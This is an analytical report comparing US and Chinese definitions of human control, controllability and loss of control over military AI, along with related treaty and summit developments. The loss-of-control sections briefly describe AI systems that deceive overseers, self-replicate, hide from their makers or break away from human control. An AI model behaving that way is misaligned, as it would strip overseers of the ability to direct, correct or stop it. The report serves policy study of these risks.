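China's recent papers leave it unclear how firmly it still holds that position. China's *Working paper* (2025), written for the November 2025 CCW meeting, contains neither the five marks nor a definition. It mentions China's earlier position papers on military AI and on AI ethics but not the 2022 paper. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' April submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), is about military AI in general. In the Chinese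 text, China asks countries to ensure that people control the weapon systems concerned (由人控制相关武器系统). This is close to the 2022 condition for acceptable weapons but omits the power to halt them.

The English and Chinese versions of the November 2025 paper also differ. The English version describes the CCW as a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations" about technologies related to autonomous weapons, while the Chinese version describes it as a platform for 规范 (regulating) their military use. China used the same verb in 2022 for what countries should do with acceptable weapons. The English version therefore makes China seem less committed to rules than the Chinese version does.

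### The Geneva decision

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. On the first day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that more than 100 states wanted a new law and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year. The CCW decides by consensus, so Russia's objections defeated that plan on 21 November.

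The 128 parties agreed on something weaker. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thoni, as announcing "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference settled on the word "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that it left open whether any future measures would be binding.

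Thoni expects the process to establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states may keep but regulate. China proposed the same two-part structure in 2022. Thoni, however, would classify weapons by the law rather than by a list of characteristics, so a munition that operators cannot recall could fall into either class.

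## Human control and human judgment

The description of autonomous weapons in the UN draft settles which machines a rule would cover, but not what people must do when they use one. American and Chinese texts contain four ideas about that, which officials often treat as interchangeable:

- Meaningful human control means that people's part in using a weapon is informed and effective, not merely formal.
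- Appropriate levels of human judgment are the Pentagon's standard. Designers must leave commanders and operators room to use as much judgment over force as the situation calls for.
- Controllability (可控性), in the Chinese glossary, is people's ability to direct, supervise, suspend or end what an AI system does.
- A human can be in, on or out of the loop, meaning the cycle in which a system finds and attacks targets. Someone in the loop must approve each attack. Someone on the loop can stop an attack but need not approve it, and someone out of the loop can do neither.

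An engineer could usually tell from a diagram of the system whether anyone is in the loop. The other three ideas also depend on things a diagram doesn't show, such as what people know, how well they have trained and who is accountable for mistakes.

### A think tank's definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from campaigners. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace it to a report on British policy that the group Article 36 published in 2013. Their paper is a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and Brookings took the American glossary's whole entry from it. The entry has three components:

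- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre show what the word "meaningful" excludes by describing a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, so a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences.

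Horowitz and Scharre then looked at weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and all the information comes from sensors and computers. They still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot also understands the missile and the situation and can judge whether the shot is lawful. They also count the automatic defences that at least 30 countries had against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. The crews control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, switching the system on and watching it, but do not approve each shot.

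In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, asked for full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre rejected these stricter tests, arguing that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. This is a good reason not to demand an abort function for every weapon, but it is less convincing for weapons that search for targets. A rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed, whereas a munition that searches for two hours can encounter a situation that nobody considered at launch.

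The campaigners also wanted control specifically over selecting and engaging targets, which is what "meaningful human control" means in Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). Read strictly, this definition excludes any weapon that is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, because such a weapon selects its own targets. Many of these weapons could still satisfy the three components in the American glossary. The American experts thus kept the campaigners' phrase but gave it a meaning that the Pentagon could accept. This is less surprising given Scharre's part in writing the primer. He led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09 in 2012, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

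The glossary also leaves out a legal question that the primer raises. Some experts regard meaningful human control as a way to comply with the existing laws of war. Others regard it as a separate duty, so that a weapon could meet all the existing rules and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between these views, but a treaty would have to, because on the first view a requirement of meaningful human control adds no new prohibition.

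### Why the Pentagon writes "judgment"

The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not use the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". The American glossary defines that phrase in one chapter and quotes the directive's requirement in the next, under "Human judgment", but does not explain how the two ideas relate.

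The Pentagon adopted its wording in 2012, a year before Article 36's report, so it was not originally rejecting "meaningful human control". It did reject the phrase in 2023, when it revised the directive and kept "judgment" even though delegates at the UN talks had been debating meaningful human control since 2014. The directive gives no reason, but American diplomats had argued in a 2018 working paper for the talks that governments interpreted "human control" too differently for the phrase to help the discussion. They defended "appropriate" as a flexible word, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the task.

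A commander who studies an area, chooses a weapon and sets a time limit has exercised judgment in advance, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that somebody still can. The Pentagon's wording therefore suits missiles that crews cannot recall and guns that fire faster than people can react, both of which the US armed forces want to keep. It also leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

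That flexibility has drawn criticism. Human Rights Watch accepted that the wording recognises the value of human judgment, but said the 2023 revision missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard "has lacked a clear definition". It also describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The draft requires that people be able to supervise these systems and to intervene or terminate, and that the systems record how they selected targets. An American law with these provisions would come much closer to China's condition that a weapon is acceptable only if people can halt it.

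The Senate committee's draft would also require the department to ensure that personnel exercise judgment with all the systems the bill covers. The directive mainly requires designers to "allow" people to exercise judgment, and a weapon can meet that requirement even if its crew never exercises any. Under one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, personnel "will exercise" appropriate judgment and care.

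Article 36 was less concerned with the wording. In a briefing paper that Horowitz and Scharre quote, it listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among other terms for the same or a similar idea. The substantive disagreement is over which weapons meet the standard.

### Final confirmation

In entry 23, the Chinese experts write that meaningful human control is a concept from scholars' papers, not an official military term. They understand it to mean that people give the final confirmation (最后确认) at critical points in a mission, such as target verification, lock-on and the moment before a strike, and do not rely entirely on the predictions or judgments of sensors and weapons.

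The Chinese entry thus specifies when people must act, whereas the American entry specifies what they must know. An operator who approves a strike based on one blurred picture has given final confirmation, but may not have enough information to satisfy the American components. A well-informed commander who launches a searching munition may satisfy the American components, although nobody gives final confirmation before the strike.

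In the Chinese glossary's entry on the chain of decision, the AI system also performs "target confirmation" (目标确认), in which it verifies what the target is and confirms that attacking it is lawful under the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A person who then gives final confirmation may only be endorsing the system's answer to a legal question. The American entry requires operators themselves to know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. The Chinese clause about not relying entirely on the system suggests that the Chinese experts want people to make some assessment of their own, but its entry does not specify how much.

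The English edition of the Tsinghua CISS glossary omits the word "final" and describes weapon systems that "are confirmed by humans" at critical points. If a person's confirmation is final, the system should not switch to another target afterwards, but it might if the person only has to confirm at some point. The phrase is also odd English, because people confirm targets and strikes rather than weapons.

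The heading also differs from the usual Chinese term. Tsinghua CISS calls the concept 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control", whereas Chinese writers on autonomous weapons normally use 有意义的人类控制, "meaningful human control". 目的 means purpose or aim, so the CISS term describes what the controller intends. 意义 means meaning or significance, and the usual term sets a standard for the control itself. An officer who approves every target the software proposes, in order to win the battle quickly, exercises purposeful control that is not meaningful in the campaigners' sense.

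The glossary does not explain this choice of term. Perhaps the experts wanted to stress a deliberate act, which would fit a definition based on confirmation, or the term may just be a loose translation. Readers of the English edition will not notice, because its heading is "Meaningful human control". A Chinese officer who searches the glossary for the usual term will not find it.

Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese working group, used this term to explain the purpose of the glossaries in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a joint webinar. Dong said the two teams were looking for a common definition and also mapping how each country's technological traditions, security culture and sense of risk shape its understanding. The published entries show that one side stresses confirmation and the other information, but they don't explain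 why.

### Controllability and the life cycle

Controllability (可控性), which the working group notes is "also known as 'human control'" (又称为"人类控制"), has more official backing in China. Its sources include two Chinese foreign ministry position papers, one on military AI (2021) and one on AI ethics (2022). According to the definition, human judgment should be part of research, development, deployment and use, so that people can effectively direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or end what an AI system does. The definition also calls for accountability mechanisms that make humans ultimately responsible.

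Controllability (可控性) is a property of a system over its whole life, whereas final confirmation is something a person does at a particular moment. The suffix 性 works like "-ity" in English, turning "controllable" into a noun. Suppose engineers train a targeting system on pictures of desert warfare, and an army then uses it in a city, with an operator confirming every strike. The army has met the condition in entry 23, but the system may still have poor controllability if nobody evaluated it for cities, nobody can suspend it when its errors become obvious, and nobody is responsible for the decision to deploy it. A system can also have good controllability before it has fired a shot.

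The term 人类控制 (human control) can cause confusion because it is another name for controllability, while "purposeful human control" means final confirmation. A Chinese diplomat who promises 人类控制 could mean either. If the diplomat means controllability, an American who asks whether a person will approve each strike is asking about something else.

The Chinese experts and the Pentagon both consider control and judgment, but they relate the two differently. The Chinese definition of human control includes human judgment (人类的判断), which the experts treat as a means of control. For the Pentagon, judgment is the standard that a weapon has to meet, and the controls on the operator's screen help the weapon meet it.

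The American glossary defines "AI controllability" as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making process and output. It covers the ability to switch off a misbehaving system separately, under "AI governability", using a definition from the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Chinese 可控性 covers parts of both and adds accountability. The difference is clearest for a large neural network that its operators can turn off but whose decisions they cannot explain. The Americans could call it governable but not fully controllable. Under the Chinese definition it might well be controllable, because the list of abilities does not include understanding, which the Chinese experts cover under explainability.

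### Nominal control

Neither 2024 glossary has an entry for "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "human out of the loop", although the experts often use these phrases. Lu Chuanying, another member of the Chinese team, recalled at the webinar that almost everyone in the dialogue's war games had stressed the need for a human in the loop.

In the joint publication that Sisson opens, Sun Chenghao argues that the right human role depends on the task. For nuclear command and control, and for identifying targets in lethal operations, Sun wants people strictly in or on the loop. Sun argues that some reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually leave people out of the loop, provided the systems are reliable and people can trace their actions afterwards. Sun also warns that in many systems that nominally have a human in or on the loop, the person's role shrinks to "formal approval or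 symbolic oversight", with little real chance to intervene. Sun concludes that states must be able to demonstrate human control, not merely assert it.

To show how far the four ideas diverge, the table applies them to three arrangements in which an army uses software to find targets. It lists the American and Chinese entries on meaningful human control separately because they often lead to different answers.

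| Arrangement | Place in the loop | American entry on meaningful human control | Chinese entry 23 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Controllability (可控性) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each target within ten seconds | In | Only if the operator knows enough to judge lawfulness | Yes, at least formally | Probably, if the display supports an informed decision | Depends on whether people can also correct or suspend the system |
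| A commander approves an area and a time window, and the weapon chooses targets | Out, if there is no link after launch | Possibly | No, unless the launch counts as the last critical point | Possibly | Doubtful without a link |
| A supervisor can only abort | On | Yes, if others set sound rules and the supervisor understands the system | No, because nobody confirms | Usually | Partly, because the supervisor can end an attack but not direct it |

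The operator with ten seconds is close to the case of the light bulb if all the operator sees is a picture and a probability, even though requiring approval for every action seems to give the operator the most control. At one target every ten seconds, a six-hour shift would contain 2,160 decisions. A shortage of time does not by itself rule out control, which depends on whether the operator has grounds for refusing. Horowitz and Scharre accept that pilots decide in seconds, and ten seconds may be plenty for an operator who has watched the same building all morning. The directive similarly requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make informed decisions about targets.

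Armies could test Sun's warning in this case by having instructors add false targets, such as ambulances, to the queue during an exercise and count how many the operators reject. A low count would show that approval is symbolic, regardless of what is written in the manual. Neither glossary proposes such a test, but it would produce a measure of "meaningful" control that two governments could discuss without revealing any software.

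The two sides disagree most about the case in which a commander approves an area and a time window. For example, a munition might search a square of sea, 20 kilometres on each side, for two hours after the commander has checked that no civilian ships are there. The Pentagon treats limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions as evidence of appropriate judgment. Under the American entry, whether the commander has exercised appropriate judgment depends on how long the commander's information stays true. A fishing boat doing ten knots can cross the whole square in little more than an hour, so the commander may know almost nothing about the area by the time the munition attacks. A ten-minute window would be much easier to justify.

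The Chinese glossary calls this arrangement "operation authorization" (行动授权). People grant an AI system specific powers, under clear rules and restrictions, and the system makes decisions within that scope "under human supervision and control". A munition without a link has no human supervision after launch. If it has a link and somebody is watching, the authorisation could satisfy the definition of controllability, but it would still lack the final confirmation that entry 23 requires.

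A supervisor who can only abort is like a sailor beside a ship's defensive gun. A missile detected six kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second reaches the ship in 20 seconds. That is enough time to stop the gun if the sailor already suspects a mistake, but hardly enough to investigate. People therefore exercise most of their control earlier, when they decide when to switch the gun on and what it may shoot at. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defences shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of the "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and it is unclear which human is responsible.

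The Chinese texts also contradict each other on the gun. The government's 2022 paper treats weapons as acceptable if they always remain under human control and people can halt them at any time. The gun meets this standard because the sailor can halt it at any time. But the sailor does not confirm any shot, so the gun is not under "purposeful human control" as the scholars define it in entry 23. The experts could resolve this by limiting entry 23 to attacks on people or to offensive weapons.

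### The nuclear statement of 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. The Chinese readout contains the same commitment (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定). Kahl noted at the webinar that the experts had agreed on this aim before the presidents endorsed it, but the timing alone does not show that the glossary influenced the presidents.

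The Chinese sentence is slightly ambiguous. It most naturally means that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the English. Grammatically, it could also mean upholding a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. Human control would then cover how the weapons are used as well as whether to use them.

Later paraphrases drift in that direction. Kahl and Xiao Qian, who helped to start the dialogue on the Chinese side, both refer to decisions on nuclear use, although Xiao adds the word "always". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the Chinese team, Sun describes a principle that nuclear weapons themselves are always under human control. Qi, in the same collection, writes that humans retain "control over nuclear weapons" and misdates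 the meeting to December. Taken literally, Sun's version is far more demanding. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a nuclear missile in flight is no longer under human control, even if a president ordered the launch.

The readouts clearly rule out a computer that decides by itself to launch. They are less clear about a system that a leader switches on during a crisis, with instructions to retaliate if sensors detect nuclear explosions and communications fail. A government could argue that its leader made the decision in advance, much as a commander does when approving an area and a time window, though most people would expect the statement to forbid such a system. This argument fails under the Chinese idea of final confirmation, because nobody confirms before the strike, but a government could still make it under the American idea of judgment.

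The statement does not restrict AI that gives advice. Software could assess whether radar signals show an attack, estimate how much time remains and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would then, much like the operator with ten seconds, be formally in control but dependent on the machine for almost everything. Qi sees this as the main difficulty. Militaries embed AI at many points in systems that combine people and machines, so AI at the strategic level involves more than "controlling the button". Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines for particular steps instead.

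The United States had already accepted broader wording with its allies. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) quotes a 2022 working paper in which the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Those actions arguably include assessing whether an attack is under way, whereas the statement with China covers only the decision itself. Sun suggests encouraging Britain and France to adopt the bilateral principle, but their 2022 commitment already went further.

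Sun's own rule for nuclear command would be weaker in one respect, because it permits a human on the loop. For a launch, this would mean a machine that fires unless somebody stops it. Sun probably did not intend that, since nuclear command involves many tasks besides launching. But a treaty that copied the rule would permit such a launch, which is a good reason to write "in the loop" for weapon launches.

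The Senate committee's draft is more explicit. It would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, the Arms Control Association notes, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed one in a separate bill. Under both the draft and the 2024 statement, a president could order a nuclear strike against a list of targets compiled entirely by AI.

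### Shenzhen, November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the two sides described the result differently. According to Catherine Thorbecke's article *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

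China had used the phrase before. The Chinese glossary's 2024 entry on trustworthy AI ends by calling for AI to be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), and the 2022 paper applies the same Chinese words to acceptable autonomous weapons. In the glossary, the phrase covers all AI, including civilian systems, and appears alongside privacy and data security. If "human control" here means controllability, the Shenzhen wording would forbid any AI system that people cannot suspend or end, such as a munition without a recall link or a program that copies itself across the internet, but it would not require a person to approve each attack. Without that definition, the phrase is too general to forbid anything, because every government can say that its AI is under control.

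Bessent's version concerns only military decisions, but it covers far more of them than the nuclear statement does. It would apply to an infantry attack, an air strike or an order for spare parts. Taken literally, it would forbid the logistics systems that Sun would eventually let run without people. However, it requires only that a person be involved, and someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is involved in every shot.

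A ship's gun that fires without waiting for the sailor breaks the rule if each shot counts as a decision. If the decision is instead to switch the gun on, the rule permits it, along with every other weapon that somebody has to activate, and Directive 3000.09 could then stay as it is.

There is also no agreed Chinese text to compare with Bessent's "involved". An interpreter could have used 参与 (take part) or 介入 (step in), and neither means control. China's 2022 paper treats involvement and control as separate when it describes a fully autonomous weapon as one that operates without human involvement or control (介入和控制). If Xi's side understood the agreement as a promise of 控制 (control), it expects more than Bessent described. The two governments could settle the wording in the official AI dialogue that their leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch, according to Xiao and colleagues. They would need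 to decide which decisions the promise covers and whether a person must approve those decisions or only be able to stop them.

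## Loss of control, escalation and strategic stability

Most entries in the 2024 glossaries describe machines and the people who operate them. According to Tsinghua CISS, the two teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk at the twelfth round of their dialogue, held in Munich in February 2025, and each team defined nine of them.

The American experts added nine terms to the Brookings glossary on 15 March 2025: catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", strategic stability and dual-use technology. They added a tenth, almost certainly "loss of control", on 20 January 2026. The same day, Tsinghua CISS released its own paper on that term by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who sits on the Chinese working group.

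### Two definitions of loss of control

The American experts define loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They list misalignment (the system pursues goals that people did not intend), deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. They cite no source, but all four also appear in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes. These causes are only examples, so a loss of control caused by a jammed radio link could also fit the definition.

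Li found no established definition of 失控 (loss of control) for AI in Chinese writing, so Li defined it as the absence of control. Li defined control as mastering something and keeping it within bounds, which requires people to assess it accurately and correct its course. An AI system is therefore out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot exercise effective oversight and intervention.

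The two definitions differ most in how they use "or" and "and". "Unable to direct or oversee" most naturally means that people can do neither. Under Li's definition, control requires both oversight and intervention, so the lack of either counts as loss of control. So does a system's failure to follow the intended objectives, even when people are watching and able to step in.

| Case | American definition | Li's definition |
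|---|---|---|
| A drone ignores commands, but its camera still shows the operator what it is doing | No, because people can still oversee it | Yes |
| A navigation program steers a ship off course until a sailor corrects it | No | Yes, because it did not follow the intended objective |
| A program copies itself across networks and hides from its makers | Yes | Yes |
| Officers could check an AI system's advice but always accept it | No, because they are able to check | Possibly, if their oversight is not effective |

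Under Li's definition, even an ordinary malfunction is a loss of control. Li's proposed measures fit this reading and include filters that check a large model's inputs and outputs for data leaks, malicious prompts and unexpected content. Many American engineers would call such filtering security or quality control.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), following the International AI Safety Report, uses the term passive loss of control for cases where people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their rivals are doing the same. The officers in the last row are an example. In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight. All four causes in the American entry suggest the active kind.

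Li also quotes an official Chinese scenario of the active kind, in which an AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Of these, only self-replication is also on the American list. The scenario's Chinese heading is 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", but the English edition translates it as "loss of human control", so English readers cannot tell it from the much broader 失控.

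English has no settled definition either. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and compared them by severity and by how hard it would be to stop the harm. The AI safety organisation then proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than a national-level emergency.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty.
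- Strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

Some definitions set a much higher threshold on this scale than the two glossaries do. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report requires there to be "no clear path to regaining control". According to the full *Playbook*, experts at the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai described systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. Neither glossary requires the harm to be large or lasting. Li's definition includes most of what Apollo calls deviation, so a Chinese count of "loss of control" incidents could be far higher than an American one even if both countries had the same accidents.

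### Weapons knowledge

Li also lists a kind of 失控 that the English term "loss of control" does not suggest, which is loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The item comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards committee under China's internet regulator published in September 2025. Models learn basic weapons science from their training data, and the framework warns that terrorists could use them, together with tools that retrieve further documents, to design and make such weapons.

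Americans usually call this misuse or proliferation. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it "CBRN misuse" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and discuss loss of human control separately. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also classifies help with such weapons as misuse, separate from misalignment. The Chinese list of weapons includes missiles, while the American one instead includes radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs.

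Chinese grammar helps to explain the grouping. The term before 失控 names what is out of control, which here is the knowledge. The AI may be working normally and doing exactly what the terrorist asks. Such a case meets Li's own definition only if the "human-intended objectives" are the developer's and not the user's, and Li does not specify whose they are.

At other times, Chinese experts separate the two ideas. The first version of the framework, from 2024, listed weapons knowledge among the risks of applying AI and AI beyond human control among its indirect effects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In a March 2026 essay collection from Tsinghua CISS, Li and other members of the Chinese team describe terrorists' use of AI as 滥用 (misuse).

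A joint promise to "prevent loss of control" could therefore mean different work for each side. Li's measures include managing more closely who uses AI and for what purpose, to prevent misuse in weapons fields. An American negotiator expecting to discuss shutdown tests might be surprised to find customer checks in the draft. The nearest American entry is "dual-use technology", which covers goods and technologies with both civil and military uses, such as software, lasers and special materials.

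The English edition of Li's paper also mistranslates this passage. It renders 如不能有效管控 ("if people cannot manage this effectively") as "Without insufficient management", which taken literally means that good management causes the danger. Most readers will guess the intended meaning. Li may have copied the mistake from the framework's official English version.

The term 失控风险, the risk that AI will get out of control, is also translated inconsistently. The framework's English edition uses "loss-of-control AI risks" in one place and "uncontrolled risks" in another, while China Daily's report on the framework used "runaway risks". "Uncontrolled risks" could mean any risks that nobody manages.

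### Overall control and effective control

Li also proposes two tests from international law, which courts use to decide when a state is responsible for fighters who are not its own soldiers. In 1986 the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which Nicaraguan rebels broke the law, and found that it did not. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić.

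In Li's summary, a state has overall control of an armed group if it funds, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the act in question. Li suggests that both tests would apply by analogy if "the AI system" replaced the armed group.

The replacement gives odd results. A navy that buys a drone, trains its software and plans its patrols has overall control of it almost by definition, even while the drone attacks the wrong ship, because the ability to stop the attack is not part of the test. Effective control has the opposite problem. A weapon that selects its own targets strikes without a direct order for each one, so its owner would lack effective control even when the weapon worked as intended.

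The tests fit machines badly because courts use them to decide whether a state is responsible for a particular act by fighters who have their own aims. A state's responsibility for its navy's own drone is not in doubt. Adopting the effective control test for machines could even do harm, because a government could argue that it had not ordered a strike and was therefore not responsible for it. The 2024 Chinese entry on controllability instead requires that humans always remain responsible.

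*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting and achieving goals rather than as power over something else, which suits machines better. Under this definition, a navy that intends an uneventful patrol but ends up with a ship on fire has lost control, regardless of who gave which orders.

Li's distinction between general and specific control is still worth keeping. It resembles the difference between a commander who approves an area for a search and an operator who approves each target. The legal tests apply directly, rather than by analogy, when a state supplies an armed group with AI-enabled drones, because a court must then decide whether to attribute the group members' acts to the state.

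### Controllability and governability

Li treats loss of control as the opposite of control. Under the American entries, a system can be less than fully controllable without being out of control. For example, a large language model is not fully controllable because American "controllability" includes understanding a system's decisions, but people direct and oversee such models every day, so they have not lost control of them.

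"AI governability" includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, as well as the ability to turn a system off. If a model conceals what it is doing, its operators will not know that they need to turn it off, even if the off switch works.

An American official could therefore accurately describe the same system as both under control and not fully controllable. A Chinese listener who shares Li's starting point would hear a contradiction. The interpreter could avoid this by translating "not fully controllable" as "not fully explainable", which is closer to what the official means.

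### A fifth of the population

The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only temporarily. They define an existential risk by the same thresholds, applied to the whole world.

| | Approximate population | 20 percent |
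|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 68 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million |
| World | 8.3 billion | 1.66 billion |

The population thresholds are extremely high. Shanghai has about 25 million people, less than 2 percent of China's population, so destroying the whole city would fall far short of the Chinese threshold. A war that permanently harmed a fifth of the people in both countries would be a catastrophe for each, but the 348 million victims would be only about 4 percent of humanity. If nobody elsewhere were harmed, a war would have to harm about 95 percent of Americans and Chinese to reach the existential threshold.

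The infrastructure threshold is much lower because the definition has no minimum duration for the damage. A cyberattack that cut off electricity, water and telephones across most of a country for one day might count as catastrophic even if it didn't kill many people.

Brookings cites *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith's history of American defence planning in the 1960s, for both sets of thresholds. The thresholds closely match the Pentagon's standard for "assured destruction" in that decade. After absorbing a Soviet first strike, American forces were supposed to be able to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Planners wanted to know how much damage would deter an enemy, not how much would leave a society, still less humanity, unable to recover.

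Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two scholars in Shanghai, warn against this kind of borrowing in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025). They argue that analogies between AI and nuclear technology overlook how differently the two work and cause harm, and that a Cold War frame leaves out every country except the two main rivals. The American thresholds are open to the first criticism because they apply to "an event", a term that fits a nuclear exchange but not the slow loss of human influence over institutions, which some researchers also count as loss of control.

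Since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work in the early 2000s, writers on the subject have usually used "existential risk" to mean human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster that harmed 1.66 billion people would meet the Brookings definition but not Bostrom's, because more than 6 billion people would be unharmed and might well rebuild. If an AI system permanently took power over a healthy population with working power stations, that would meet Bostrom's definition, but it might not meet the Brookings one unless losing self-government counts as "harm".

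Chinese usage adds to the confusion. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer translate, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives AI-assisted development of weapons of mass destruction as an example of existential risk. Whether such a weapon could reach the Brookings or the Bostrom threshold depends on the weapon.

Framework 2.0 has five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on how intelligent an AI system is, and where and how widely people use it. Regulators can apply these criteria before anything goes wrong. The American thresholds measure only damage, so they are of little help in deciding whether a particular system is dangerous.

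### Escalation and crisis

The American definitions of intentional and unintentional escalation both begin with an increase in the intensity or scope of military activities. The increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, or provoke a response that does. The two sides need not agree on the threshold, so sinking an uncrewed vessel is escalation if one government regards it as an act of war, even if the other regards it as damage to property.

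Escalation is intentional if the state meant it to happen. Strategists often divide unintentional escalation into two kinds. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, as when a missile goes astray. In inadvertent escalation, a state does what it planned but fails to foresee that the other side will regard it as crossing a line. The American experts, who adapted their wording from a 2024 RAND primer, use one term for both.

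It would be better to keep the two problems apart for AI, because their remedies differ. Testing may prevent a drone from firing at the wrong ship, but it won't stop a drone that follows an aircraft carrier as ordered from alarming the carrier's captain. Addressing the second problem requires communication between the two forces, or at least more time to think. For this reason, the Chinese and European experts who met under Tsinghua CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages.

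The American entry on an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" describes two situations. In the first, the design or failure of an AI-powered military asset starts a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. For example, even if both countries' programs work as specified, one might classify a burst of radar activity as preparation for an attack and jam the radar, and the other might then classify the jamming as an attack and fire.

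In the second situation, a government uses an AI-powered asset deliberately, by accident or without authorisation during a crisis. This can happen even if the AI works properly. Governments in the crisis have little confidence that they know which of their own actions will escalate it or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate. Such doubts predate AI. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigational error, and Soviet leaders had to guess why it was there.

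The second part of the entry would apply to almost any serious crisis involving an AI-enabled drone. "AI-powered" will exclude little if Kahl is right about how far military AI will spread. The first part is more useful because it describes a danger the machines themselves create, a sequence of automatic reactions too fast for officials to interrupt.

### Strategic stability

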